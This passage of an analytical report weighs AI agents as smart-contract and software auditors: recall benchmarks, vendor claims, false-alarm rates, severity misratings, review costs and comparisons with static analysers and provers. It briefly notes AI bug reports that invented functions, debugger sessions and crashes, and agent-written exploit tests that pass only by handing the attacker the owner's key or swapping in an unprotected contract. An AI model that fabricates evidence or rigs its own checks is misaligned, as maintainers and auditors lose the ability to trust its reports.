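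Claude Opus 4.8 found two more bugs with skills available, but it never opened any, so the skills can't explain the difference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also opened none, and it found three fewer bugs in one scaffold and two fewer in another. Changes of two or three bugs are evidently noise. GPT-5.5 opened skills in all 40 audits. Over three repeats, it found 78 or 79 bugs without them and 95 to 100 with them, a gain far too large to be noise. It also reported 7% to 43% more findings, depending on the run.

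Contamination may inflate these scores, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, and the risk is greater for newer models. Twelve of the 83 skills also include case studies or records of past incidents, which might overlap with the answer key.

A more recent test by the audit firm Dedaub, published in November 2026, gave less encouraging results. Mansouri describes in *AI Smart Contract Audit* how Dedaub took eight of its past audits, hid the reports and had a range of agents audit the same code. The reports listed 61 bugs rated critical, high or medium. The newest models tested were Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

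Six of the audits covered Solidity code and included 22 of those bugs. The median agent found 45% of them, up from 23% when Dedaub ran the same test in June. All the agents together found 73%, up from 59%. The best agent built for audits found 60%, though Dedaub had so far rerun its heaviest system, the top scorer, on only four of the six audits. That system cost about $756 per 10,000 lines of code, compared with $13 to $22 for a single short prompt to one of the flagship models.

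Severity seemed to matter a great deal.

| Severity | Bugs in Dedaub's reports | Found by at least one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 6 |
| High | 14 | 11 |
| Medium | 39 | 15 |
| Total | 61 | 32 |

Mansouri concludes that agents catch the obvious bugs and miss the subtle ones, especially in business logic and accounting. This may well be right, but 28 of the 61 bugs in the table come from a single audit of code in Move, a less common contract language. The agents found nine of those 28, so that audit accounts for 19 of the 29 bugs that every agent missed, including at least 14 of the 24 medium-severity ones. Dedaub's figures therefore can't separate the difficulty of medium-severity bugs from the difficulty of Move.

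Several differences could explain why newer models scored 45% on Dedaub's test when GPT-5.5 scored 66% on EVMbench. Dedaub included medium-severity bugs, which EVMbench leaves out, and its 45% is a median across many setups, whereas 66% is the best model's score. Models may also have benefited less on Dedaub's test from having contest reports in their training data. With 22 bugs, the 45% is uncertain, and its Wilson interval runs from about 27% to 65%.

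Dedaub sells human audits, so it has a reason to find that they are still necessary. It also ran each agent only once. But it reported the improvement since June as well as the shortfall, and it counted the serious bugs that its own auditors had missed.

### What vendors report about their own tools

Several companies sell agents built for contract audits and publish recall figures for them.

| Product | Test | Recall, as reported by the vendor | Comparison |
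|---|---|---|---|
| AuditAgent (Nethermind) | EVMbench, all 40 codebases | 67% | 47% for Claude Opus |
| Kai (Dria) | EVMbench | 64.2% | |
| Cecuro | 90 contracts that attackers had exploited | 92% | 34% for a plain agent on the same model |

Nethermind skipped no codebases, and its score includes only findings that passed the tool's own filter. Nethermind reported in a later post that recall was 74% before filtering, so the filter removed about eight real bugs along with the false alarms. Three of the 40 codebases were already in the company's internal benchmark, which may have given the tool a slight advantage.

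AuditAgent's 67%, which Nethermind published on 7 April 2026, comes to about 80 bugs. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days later and found 79 without a specialised tool in the test by Gao and colleagues. Dria's own figure for Kai is about two bugs lower. A specialised product's lead over plain models can evidently disappear within a month unless the vendor also moves to the new model. Dedaub saw the same trend between June and the autumn, when the gap between its best specialised agent and a plain model narrowed from 17 points to 15, although both had improved a lot.

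Cecuro's result is harder to interpret. *Purpose-Built AI Security Agent Detected 92% of DeFi Contracts Vulnerabilities* (Security Boulevard, 2026) reports it from the company's own study. Comparing the product with a plain agent on the same model is a sensible design, and the 58-point gap is much larger than the other tests would suggest. But the company chose the contracts and ran the test, and every contract had a bug that attackers had already exploited. Someone with no stake in the product would need to repeat the test on new code before a buyer could rely on the 92% figure.

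### Whether the missed bugs stay missed

If models always missed the same kind of bug, a team could have people review the signature logic and the accounting and leave the rest to the agent. Peng and colleagues come close to this view, writing that finding the Sequence bugs requires a level of abstraction that current models have not demonstrated. They suggest using agents for broad coverage and human auditors for deeper analysis.

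Later results don't support a fixed boundary. Claude Opus 4.6 missed 63 of the 120 bugs in March. GPT-5.5 missed 20 in its best run with skills, so it found at least 43 of the 63 that Opus 4.6 missed. On Dedaub's Move audit, the agents found 3 of the 28 bugs at first and 9 about four months later. These totals don't show whether any model can now find the two Sequence bugs, since both could be among the 20 that GPT-5.5 missed.

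The same model can miss different bugs from run to run. GPT-5.5 without skills found exactly 79 bugs in two of its three runs. Those bugs accounted for 49.7% of the total contest prize money in one run and 64.3% in the other, so they can't have been the same 79. Some of what a single run misses is therefore due to chance, and a second run may find it.

Better instructions also help models find some of the bugs they would otherwise miss. *Knowledge Over Parameters* (Sun, 2026) describes EvoVuln, a method that builds up written procedures for detecting particular types of contract bug. With these procedures, a small, cheap model scored 19 points higher on F1 than a much larger model without them, and the procedures also worked with other models without retraining. However, the test covered only five types of bug, and part of the gain may be fewer false alarms, since F1 reflects those as well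 as missed bugs. Together with the effect of skills on GPT-5.5, this result suggests that models often miss bugs they could recognise if directed to look for them.

Different models also seem to miss different things. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a test on ordinary open-source software in which three models produced 121 distinct potential issues. All three reported only one of these, and 100 came from a single model. Some may be false alarms, which different models seldom share, so the overlap on real bugs is probably larger. The pattern appears weaker in BlockSec's 22 incidents, of which the best configuration found 13 and all configurations together found 18.

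The News International's *No single AI model wins at vulnerability detection* (2026) reports on a comparison of 11 models on Android, smart-device and blockchain code, in which none was reliably ahead. A team would probably miss fewer bugs by running two or three different models than by spending the same budget on one model at its highest setting, although none of these studies compared the two at equal cost.

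For now, even several models together miss some bugs. In Dedaub's test, all the agents combined missed 6 of the 22 serious Solidity bugs. Mansouri places the remaining misses in business logic, accounting and the protocol's own specification. Models had trouble with the same areas in March, though they now find more bugs overall.

### Turning a recall score into a number of bugs

Suppose an agent's recall is r and it finds k real bugs. The code then probably contained about k/r, of which the agent missed

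k(1 − r)/r

If the agent found five real bugs, this gives about six missed bugs at Dedaub's median of 45%, two to three at the 66% GPT-5.5 scored alone, and about one at the 81% it averaged with skills. The estimate depends far more on r than on anything else, and a team should take r from a test on similar code and bugs of similar severity. For an ordinary Solidity audit that includes medium-severity bugs, Dedaub's figure is a better starting point than EVMbench's.

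The formula breaks down when the agent finds nothing. It then gives zero missed bugs whatever the recall, although a weak auditor that finds nothing has shown very little. In that case the team has to begin with a guess at how many bugs such code usually contains. EVMbench averages three high-severity bugs per codebase. If an agent had the same chance of finding each one, independently of the others, it would find all three with probability r³:

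| Recall | Chance of finding all three |
|---|---|
| 47.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March) | 11% |
| 65.8% (GPT-5.5) | 28% |
| 81% (GPT-5.5 with skills, average of three runs) | 53% |

The chances of finding different bugs in the same codebase are not independent. An agent that understands a codebase tends to find several of its bugs, while one that misunderstands it may find none, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in ten of the 40 codebases. The true chance of finding every bug is therefore somewhat higher than in the table, and the misses are concentrated in fewer projects. Even so, an agent with seemingly high recall can miss a serious bug in nearly half of all audits.

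Manuel Aráoz, a co-founder of OpenZeppelin, wrote in May 2026 that coding agents are "superhuman at finding vulnerabilities", and added that defenders have to fix every bug while an attacker needs only one. Gao and colleagues quote him at the start of their paper. A model could be better than human auditors and still miss many bugs, because human auditors miss many too. In Dedaub's test, the agents found 16 serious bugs, two high and 14 medium, that the firm's own auditors had overlooked in audits done before Dedaub used AI in its work. Of the 77 serious bugs that either group found, the auditors found 61 and the agents combined found 48.

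From those numbers, we can roughly estimate how many bugs both sides missed using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate animal populations. The agents found 32 of the auditors' 61 bugs, or 52%. If the 48 serious bugs they found in total are also 52% of all the serious bugs in the code, there are about 92. That leaves around 15 bugs across the eight projects that neither the auditors nor any agent found. The estimate assumes that bugs that are hard for people are no harder than average for a model. This is unlikely to be true, so the real number is probably higher.

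## Telling real findings from false alarms

A team can miss fewer bugs by running several agents and keeping every report, but someone then has to check which reports are true. In published results, the share of reports that are wrong ranges from zero to more than 90%, largely because researchers tested different things.

### How many reports are wrong

SRLabs, which audits the Polkadot blockchain, gave an early figure in *Enhancing our Code Audits with AI* (2025). About 80% of the findings its AI tools reported were false, though they sounded plausible at first. SRLabs gives no count or breakdown by model. It ran the tools only after its auditors had finished, as a check on their work. Reviewing the false alarms took time, but the tools also found a handful of real bugs that the auditors had missed, some of them of high severity.

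Sherlock's *Web3 Audit Benchmark* gives exact counts, but it covers only one codebase, and Sherlock was testing its own product. On 7 February 2026, Sherlock had ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its own tool audit the contracts of a trading platform for digital collectibles. A security researcher who had not worked on the tool then judged every finding.

| System | Findings | Judged valid | Not valid |
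|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 8 | 4 | 4 (50%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 1 | 15 (94%) |
| Sherlock AI 2.2 | 38 | 21 | 17 (45%) |

The two general models had one attempt each, and their instructions asked for 8 to 20 findings, which encouraged a model that found only three bugs to add at least five more. The reviewer also rejected findings that lacked a concrete mechanism. Claude's findings were very short, so some of the rejected ones may have been correct. Sherlock also counted findings inconsistently. It counted an informational finding as valid for ChatGPT but not for Claude, and another of the four findings credited to ChatGPT was a duplicate.

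Sherlock AI reported 21 valid findings, compared with ChatGPT's 4. The difference in precision is less clear, because ChatGPT made only eight reports and the Wilson interval for its 50% precision runs from about 22% to 78%.

Neither test shows how often a tool flags sound code, because nobody counted the sound code. *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development* measured this with 88 pairs of contracts, one buggy and one sound, each pair testing for one bug. After telling names were removed from the code, the models, all fairly cheap, wrongly reported the tested bug in 9% to 35% of the sound contracts and found it in 15% to 43% of the buggy ones. Grok 4.1 Fast in its reasoning mode, one of the better models, had rates of 27% and 43%. At those rates, if one contract in 50 had the bug instead of one in two, about 97% of this model's reports of it would be wrong.

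Even these rates leave out most of what the models wrote, because the study scored only reports of the bug each pair was built around. Grok's non-reasoning version reported 871 problems in the 176 contracts, about five in each, and named the tested bug in 66 of the contracts. The study didn't judge whether the other problems were real.

Gulamov's 2025 benchmark, *CTFBench*, includes contracts that have no bugs, so every alarm on them is false. Its "overreporting index" is the number of these alarms divided by the lines of code. An index of 0.01 means one false alarm per 100 lines, or 30 in a codebase of 3,000 lines. A buyer can use the index to estimate how many false alarms they would have to check, and it doesn't change with how common bugs are. Gulamov pairs it with recall on small contracts that each contain one planted bug. The method needs contracts that are certain to be sound, and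 it is easiest to be certain about small ones. Results on small contracts may understate the false alarms on a large project, where the code that makes a function safe is often in another file.

The lowest false-positive figure is for a different kind of bug. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects, sent 372 reports to the maintainer of radare2, a tool for reverse-engineering compiled programs. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), the maintainer's account, describes no false positives among them. The scanner runs the program and verifies the failure before reporting it, so each report came with a crash log and a way to reproduce the crash. None of the contract figures above covers a model released after February 2026. Current models may do better, but the radare2 result is weak evidence that they do, because contract bugs seldom allow such a check.

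### Why models report bugs that are not there

A model may mistake a name for a description of what the code does. Each pair of contracts has a buggy version and a sound one, and the original files name the tested bug in both. With those names in place, GPT-OSS 120b reported the bug in 31 of the buggy contracts and 31 of the sound ones, so its reports didn't help tell them apart.

The paper attributes the high number of false positives to cues like these, but its counts suggest that telling names did more to help the models find bugs than to cause false alarms. Across all 18 setups (some models ran both locally and through an online service), neutral names lowered the false-positive rate only from 29% to 23%, but lowered recall from 52% to 31%. Recall figures from code with helpful names may therefore overstate how well models find bugs in other code.

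Models also overlook protection outside the function they are reading. A function that pays out money may have no access check of its own because its only caller has already made the check. An agent that doesn't trace the call back to that caller will report the check as missing. *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) lists poor tracking of calls and flaws invented by the model among the main causes of false alarms.

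Reading more of the code seems to reduce false alarms. *Finding Bugs using LLMs*, a post by the database company Materialize, compares two models in a limited test. Claude Opus 4.7 found no more bugs than Opus 4.6 but raised fewer false alarms, because it checked whether each bug could occur when the whole system ran. It also used far more tokens, the units of text that providers charge for.

Sometimes the programming language itself prevents a reported attack. Two of the Tempo entries that OpenZeppelin disputed describe attacks that fail because Solidity cancels a transaction when a subtraction goes below zero. Older versions of Solidity did not do this, so a model trained on many old contracts and audit reports could easily repeat warnings that no longer apply.

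Other reports describe the code accurately but misjudge the danger, as a report on the harmless free value in the is-zero circuit would. Agents may also assume that an attacker already has the owner's private key. A finding that depends on a stolen key doesn't show a flaw in the contract unless the contract was supposed to withstand key theft.

Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, sees the same weakness in ordinary software. In his October 2026 slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, he rates AI as great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding their security context.

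### Severity labels are wrong too

An AI can find a real bug but misjudge its severity. *AI meets Cryptography 1* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) compares an AI's severity ratings with the maintainer's for seven confirmed bugs in CIRCL, Cloudflare's library of experimental cryptography. Chaliasos and Pham work with zkSecurity, a firm that audits zero-knowledge systems and sells an AI auditor.

| Bug in CIRCL | AI's rating | Cloudflare's rating |
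|---|---|---|
| Rounding error when splitting a signing key into shares | Critical | Low |
| Prover controls the security level of a proof check | High | Low |
| Signature check doesn't require messages to be distinct | Medium | High |
| Proof check confuses a number with its negative | High | Low |
| Check on a shared key that a caller can bypass | Medium | Medium (duplicate report) |
| Variable too small for the numbers used to recombine key shares | High | Medium |
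| Broken access control in an encryption scheme | Critical | Critical |

The AI's severity rating matched Cloudflare's in two cases, was too high in four and too low in one. Cloudflare rated two of the overrated bugs Low, even though they break the soundness of a proof.

zkSecurity found equally noisy ratings in a second library, from Bron Labs, and offers an explanation. The damage that a library bug does depends on the programs that call the library. The model can't see those programs, so it probably assumes the worst. Maintainers know more about them, though a rating that depends on today's callers could become too low when somebody uses the library differently.

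These errors matter because a busy team is likely to read the findings rated most severe first and may never reach the rest. If Cloudflare had read only the five reports that the AI rated High or Critical, it would have found just one bug that it also rated High or above. It would have skipped the signature bug, the only other bug that Cloudflare rated that highly.

Agreement was much higher for ordinary software. According to *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an April 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, Anthropic reported that security contractors agreed with Claude Mythos Preview's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases. Luck is very unlikely to explain the difference, because at an 89% agreement rate, two or fewer matches in seven would happen less than once in a thousand tries.

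But these results aren't directly comparable. Opus 4.6, an older model, found most of the CIRCL bugs, and Anthropic's reviewers were judging their own company's model, whereas Cloudflare had to fix the code and pay the bounties. The essay also points out that Anthropic did not publish how often Mythos flagged sound code before anyone filtered its output. zkSecurity likewise picked its seven CIRCL bugs from "many candidate findings" without saying how many there were.

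### What can confirm a finding

A crash is good evidence of a memory bug, whatever the program is meant to do. OSS Scanner built radare2 with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program as soon as it accesses memory it shouldn't. Someone still has to run the test rather than rely on the report. Stenberg's slides examine an early AI-written report in which the faulty function, the debugger session and the crash were all invented.

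A logic bug has no general signal, such as a crash, that confirms it. A lending contract that credits interest to the wrong account will run to the end without an error. To confirm such a bug, a reviewer needs an invariant, which is a rule the code should always obey, and an input that breaks it. An invariant for the lending contract might be that users' balances never add up to more than the contract holds. Logic bugs caused almost all the vulnerabilities in an earlier Anthropic study of smart contracts.

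Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) compares four ways to look for logic bugs. The test used 21 old bugs from the SQLite database and three libraries that compress data or read images, with three runs per bug for each method. Pogorelec's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) gives the results for Claude Mythos 5. In the blind setting, the model had to work out the invariant from the source code alone, while in the informed setting the researchers supplied it.

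| Method | Bugs found blind, of 21 | Bugs found when informed, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reviews the code | 11 | 20 |
| The model writes informal proofs that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| The model directs symbolic execution | 0 | 2 confirmed (13 found by reading) |
| The model assists a fuzzer | 0 | 1 |

The difference between the columns is probably the most useful result for an auditor. Mythos 5 could find nearly every bug once it knew which rule the code was breaking, so the hard part was inferring the rule. SPECA improved similarly on the Ethereum clients when experts wrote some of its rules. A team may therefore gain more from writing down its contract's invariants before an audit than from buying a more expensive search, although neither study tested contracts. Newer models are also better at inferring the rules. In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude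 Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

The study's grader ran each input on the code before and after the official fix and counted the bug as found if the results differed. An auditor can't confirm bugs in new code this way, because there is no fixed version to compare with. The test also doesn't measure a false-alarm rate, since each run could submit up to 1,000 inputs with no penalty for wrong ones.

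Findings in circuits are somewhat easier to check than findings in contracts. If an agent claims that a circuit accepts a false statement, it can supply the values, and anyone can check whether they satisfy all the equations. This check confirmed that the circuit missing its second equation accepted the claim that 5 is zero. The reviewer then only has to confirm that the statement is false, which is obvious for 5 and zero but may take some work when the circuit describes a payment system.

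### What the filters throw away

The usual way to confirm a bug in a smart contract is to write a test that carries out the suspected attack, often on a private copy of the blockchain, and checks whether a balance changed that shouldn't have. A passing test is strong evidence only if someone has read it, because the model may have given the attacker the owner's key or replaced a protected contract with an unprotected stand-in. The test would then pass even though no real attacker could do the same.

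Failing to confirm a reported bug is much weaker evidence than confirming it. In the informed trial of symbolic execution, a team that kept only confirmed findings would have discarded 11 of the 13 real bugs that Mythos 5 found by reading the code. No agent produced a profitable exploit for the recent smart contract attacks that Peng and colleagues collected, so a filter that required one would have rejected every correct report.

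Those agents date from March, and newer ones are presumably better at building attacks. How many real bugs a filter discards also depends on the type of bug. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in most of EVMbench's exploitation tasks, where the benchmark had already set up the contracts. A replay misses other bugs because they need a state that the live contract hasn't reached yet, such as the opening of a market next month. A test that looks for an attacker's profit would also miss a bug that locks up everyone's money.

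In another Anthropic project, an agent inferred properties that Python code should satisfy and wrote tests that checked them on many inputs. It found hundreds of potential bugs in widely used libraries, but the researchers still reviewed each one before reporting it. If the agent infers the wrong property, correct code will fail the test, which adds a false alarm instead of filtering one out.

The cheapest filter is to have a model check the findings again. *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development* tried a version in which the same model had to reason step by step and keep only realistic threats. The totals across all 18 setups are as follows.

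| | Ordinary instructions | Stricter instructions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reports of the tested bug | 488 | 359 | −26% |
| False reports of the tested bug | 365 | 261 | −28% |

Deleting a quarter of the reports at random would have done almost as well. The paper describes the stricter instructions as a noise filter with some cost in recall, which seems generous. (One model often failed to return readable output under these instructions, but leaving it out barely changes the picture.)

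A separate reviewing stage can do far better. Nethermind's filter removed about three-quarters of its tool's output but only about a tenth of the known bugs the tool had found. Nethermind was testing its own product, and the May paper used cheap reviewing models, so the two results don't show which part of the design explains the difference.

A model reviewing warnings may also accept them too readily. In the May paper, many models that were told to try to disprove a static analyser's warnings wrote convincing arguments for them instead. Repeating the question doesn't solve this, since one false alarm appeared in every one of Snyk's runs.

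People also reject true findings because the write-up is poor, which may have happened to Claude's short reports in Sherlock's test. It is probably safer to use filters to sort findings than to delete them. Reviewers can start with the findings that have a working test and still look at the unconfirmed ones that involve large sums.

### What the checking costs

Suppose an agent reports 40 findings, of which 20% are real, as at SRLabs. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) cites two to eight hours of a maintainer's time for each report. If checking one report takes h hours and a share p of the reports is real, each real bug costs

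h/p

hours of checking. Here that comes to between 10 and 40 hours for each of the eight real bugs, or 80 to 320 hours in total. At Sherlock AI's precision of 55%, a real bug would cost about 4 to 15 hours.

At an assumed $100 an hour, the checking costs $8,000 to $32,000. The January 2026 paper on cost-efficient auditing puts the model fees for one audit at $20 to $50, so they add little to the total. Chaliasos and Pham likewise say that AI findings are cheap but trustworthy reports are not.

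A filter that removes half of the 32 false alarms and one of the eight real bugs would leave the team 17 fewer reports to check, saving between $3,400 and $13,600. If the contract holds $10 million and the discarded bug has a one-in-a-hundred chance of draining it, the expected loss is $100,000. The filter would not be worth using for this contract, but it might be for one that holds $50,000.

Two to eight hours is probably too long for obvious errors. An auditor who already knows the code may reject a report in minutes after seeing the check that the agent overlooked. According to Stenberg's slides, checking an issue takes hours to days, and higher-quality reports need more time, though the fix itself is usually quick. As agents improve, each report may therefore take longer to check, even as fewer reports are wrong.

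### Reports sent to bounty programmes

Bounty programmes show what happens when anyone can send in AI findings and somebody else has to check them. The curl project has described this in unusual detail in Stenberg (2025), *Death by a thousand slops*; Stenberg (2026), *High-Quality Chaos*; and Stenberg (2026), *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

| Period | Security reports received | Genuine vulnerabilities |
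|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| March and April 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15% to 16% |
| One week in late October 2026 | About 10 a day | 13 confirmed and awaiting publication |

In 2025, about a fifth of the reports were AI-written junk. By April 2026, nearly every report showed signs of AI help, and junk was no longer a problem. The 15% to 16% counts only vulnerabilities, and many more of the other reports than before described real bugs. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) wrote in October that AI-aided reports were typically accurate, "even if much too wordy".

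Besides better models, the end of bounty payments may also have contributed to the change. The project stopped paying bounties on 1 February 2026, which removed the incentive to submit junk reports. But Stenberg informally asked other open-source projects, and more than two dozen, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, had seen the same change. They can't all have ended a bounty programme that month, so better tools probably account for much of it.

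The workload grew anyway. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs in a single email on 5 November. The scanner rated 44 of the 45 claimed vulnerabilities as low severity. People using the same tools also tend to report the same bug, and someone has to identify each duplicate.

Blockchain projects, most of which still pay for bug reports, describe more mixed results. Cosmos Labs, which develops software for a network of blockchains, told TechBriefly (2026) that submissions had risen by 900% in a year, to between 20 and 50 a day, and that both valid and invalid reports had increased. If each took two hours to review, the work would occupy five to twelve people full-time.

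Bounty platforms have responded with their own filters. According to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, HackerOne now uses AI agents to validate submissions, and Bugcrowd has changed its rules to favour verified findings. These filters can reject real bugs for the same reasons an audit team's filters can, and the researcher who submitted the report may be the only person who has noticed the bug.

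Since 26 October, curl has handled reports of low and medium severity in public, where more people can help, and kept only the high and critical ones private. A project whose contract already holds money can't safely do the same, because an attacker could act on a public report before the team had a fix ready. Serious flaws could also easily be made public by mistake, since the AI rated CIRCL's signature bug only Medium even though it was serious.

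## Choosing between models, static analysers and formal tools for contracts

Many developers already check contracts with automated tools. *Where Do Smart Contract Security Analyzers Fall Short?* surveyed 150 developers and auditors, of whom 77% had used Slither, a static analyser, and 51% had used Mythril, which relies on symbolic execution. These tools cost almost nothing to run. A model is worth adding only if it finds bugs that the tools miss or makes their reports easier to check.

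### What each tool looks for

Slither translates a contract's source code into a simpler internal form and runs a set of detectors over it. Version 0.11.0 has nearly 100 detectors, according to *Adaptive Plan-Execute Framework for Smart Contract Security Auditing* (2025). Each one describes a pattern, such as a function that calls another contract before it updates its own records. Slither doesn't need a description of what the contract is for, and a clean result means only that no pattern matched. A long report doesn't necessarily mean the contract has serious problems, either. In *Vulnerability Assessment of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts in Ethereum*, Vella, Cinà and colleagues ran Slither on code from two language models, and over 80% of its findings were notes about coding habits or running costs.

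Mythril symbolically executes the compiled code to look for violations of its built-in rules, such as letting a stranger destroy the contract. When it finds a violation, it can output the transactions that cause it, which makes its reports easier to check than Slither's.

Some fuzzers, such as ConFuzzius, also come with built-in rules. Echidna instead tests properties that the user writes, so it can search for any bug the user can describe as a broken property.

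A prover needs written properties too. The Certora Prover combines a contract and its properties into a logical formula and uses a solver to check whether the properties hold in every state. SolCMC, which comes with the Solidity compiler, does the same for assertions inside the contract. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026) describes Kontrol, which turns a project's ordinary tests into proofs. A proved property holds for every input, which tests cannot show, but the prover checks only the properties it is given.

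Some properties also can't be expressed in a given prover's language. *Formal verification in Solidity and Move* (2025) explains that Certora's language can describe what a function should do, what must be true in every state and how a single transaction may change the state. It can't express a property such as "there is always some way to get the money out", which a contract violates if it locks up its users' funds. In *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity*, Bartoletti, Lipparini and Pompianu (2025) could express 74% of their test tasks in Certora and 38% in SolCMC.

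### Why a logic bug needs a stated rule

The lending protocol Euler Finance lost about $197 million in March 2023 because of a missing check. Gao, Zhang and colleagues explain in *LogicScan* (2026) that one function let users donate part of their collateral to the protocol's reserves. The function checked that users had enough tokens to donate, but not whether their remaining collateral still covered their debts.

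The donation function would be correct in a contract without loans, so a static analyser has no pattern to match. A fuzzer or symbolic tool with only built-in rules also finds no violation, because the balance falls by exactly the amount specified in the code. Once someone writes down the rule that collateral must cover debt after every donation, a fuzzer can search for a violation and a prover can try to prove that none is possible. A language model may work out the rule without help because its training data included a lot of lending code.

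*An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* cites an earlier study of 127 real attacks that caused $2.3 billion in total losses. Existing tools could detect the bugs behind 25% of the attacks, which accounted for only 12% of the losses.

### Results on well-known bug types

The older tools should do best on bugs that they have rules for. Early benchmarks often contained only vulnerable contracts, so they couldn't be used to measure how often a tool flags sound code. To measure this, the survey ran six analysers on 653 real contracts, 275 of them sound. The table shows the results for three of the analysers on two types of bug.

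| Tool | Reentrancy: bugs missed | Reentrancy: sound contracts flagged | Unprotected self-destruct: bugs missed | Unprotected self-destruct: sound contracts flagged | Average time per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slither | 1% | 18% | 49% | 26% | Under 2 seconds |
| ConFuzzius | 2% | 9% | 67% | 4.5% | 8 to 9 minutes |
| Mythril | 80% | 7% | 70% | 4.5% | 8 to 12 minutes |

Slither missed just one of the 95 reentrant contracts. But at these rates, if one contract in 50 had a reentrancy bug, about nine in ten of Slither's reentrancy warnings would be false alarms. In the survey, 71% of respondents said frequent false alarms reduced their confidence in a tool.

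All three tools failed on self-destruct about half the time or more, even though it has a simple definition. Mythril's poor result on reentrancy may be partly due to the 15-minute limit on each run. Its runs averaged 12 minutes, so many probably hit the limit. A run that stops early and reports nothing can easily look like a clean result.

That study left out language models. *Reentrancy Detection in the Age of LLMs* (Ressi, Spanò and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 tools and nine models on reentrancy alone. It used 432 existing contracts, mostly in old versions of Solidity, and 143 handmade examples of under 30 lines each, which test individual patterns in current Solidity. The table gives the share of contracts that each tool or model classified correctly.

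| Tool or model | Existing contracts | Handmade examples |
|---|---|---|
| Slither | 95% | 74% |
| Mythril | 86% | 67% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% |
| o4-mini | 94% | 82% |
| gpt-oss 20b | 94% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 53% |

On the existing contracts, Slither and the best model differ by one percentage point, or about four contracts, which could easily be chance. On the handmade examples, gpt-oss, a small open model that runs on a home computer, got about 19 more right than Slither. GPT-4o did little better than a coin toss on these examples, about half of which are sound.

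The comparison somewhat favours the models. Their instructions included a version of the definition the researchers used to label the contracts, whereas each tool uses its own definition of reentrancy. Slither, for instance, can flag a harmless log entry after an external call. The paper also acknowledges that the researchers used four of the OpenAI models to help recheck labels in the existing set, though gpt-oss was not one of them and still did well.

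Asking about one type of bug probably helped too. The same small model found 75% of the handmade reentrancy bugs, but only 23% of the bugs in *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development*, where it had no hint about which of 49 types to look for. The datasets differ, so this is only suggestive. That paper also cites a 2025 study in which asking about one type at a time considerably reduced false alarms.

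Several of the older tools couldn't read modern code. Four of the 12 failed on every handmade example, and a fifth failed on 78% of them. *Automated Vulnerability Injection in Smart Contracts Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with contracts into which a model had inserted bugs. All three tools it tested failed to analyse the same 13 of the 32 contracts. On the other 19, Slither raised no false alarms and found 11 of the bugs (58%). Its recall falls to 34% if the unreadable contracts count as misses, so a buyer needs to know whether a recall figure includes contracts the tool couldn't analyse.

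The tools also disagree with each other. Ressi and colleagues counted how many of the roughly 120 reentrant contracts were flagged by at least six tools, a majority, and their paper gives this number as 78 in one place and 38 in another. Either way, more than a third of the contracts were flagged by fewer than six tools, although reentrancy is the best-known contract bug.

### Results on logic bugs from real projects

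Static analysers suit small contracts with one labelled bug, because the bug usually matches a pattern. Gao, Zhang and colleagues tested their own tool, LogicScan, alongside Slither and two model-based alternatives on logic bugs from real projects. One dataset had 70 bugs from exploited contracts, and the other had 134 bugs from 65 projects in audit contests.

| Tool | Attack bugs found, of 70 | False reports | Contest bugs found, of 134 | False reports |
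|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slither | 1 | 285 | 0 | 341 |
| GPTScan with GPT-3.5 | 16 | 14 | 24 | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 43 | 192 | 52 | 231 |
| LogicScan with GPT-5 | 66 | 19 | 111 | 56 |

(GPT-5.2's found and missed contest bugs add up to only 116, so its recall there is 39% or 45%, depending on whether the other 18 count as missed. GPTScan's attack bugs have a similar gap.)

Slither, which matched the best models on reentrancy in existing contracts, found one of these 204 bugs. The comparison is a little unfair, because Slither isn't advertised as finding logic bugs and the test apparently counted its warnings about anything else as false. But adding Slither's report to GPT-5.2's would still have caught at most one more logic bug. Protocol-specific logic bugs are about seven times as common as reentrancy in Beyer's audit findings, so success on reentrancy benchmarks is weak evidence of how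 well a tool will do on a whole audit.

The table also shows how much models have changed. GPTScan, an early attempt to combine a model with static analysis, found about a fifth of the bugs with its original model and raised few false alarms. In 2023, researchers tested ChatGPT on SmartBugs, a collection of small labelled contracts, and reported reasonable recall but many false alarms. Bartoletti and colleagues cite another early study in which GPT-4 and Claude identified about 40% of the bugs in 52 attacked contracts. In the table, GPT-5.2 alone found 61% of the attack bugs, but roughly four in five of its reports were still false.

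All these attacks and contests were public, so newer models may have memorised some of them. LogicScan's figures come from its own developers, and the comparison with GPT-5.2 shows the value of LogicScan's design as a whole, not of any one part.

### Models and provers on the same properties

A prover can handle a logic bug once somebody has written the right property. Bartoletti and colleagues tested whether a language model could also check contracts against properties. They took five contracts of 28 to 303 lines, made versions with subtle changes, and wrote properties in plain English. Each task was to decide whether a property held for one version. For 494 tasks, they could also write the property in Certora's language.

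| | Certora | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Said the property holds | 254 | 262 |
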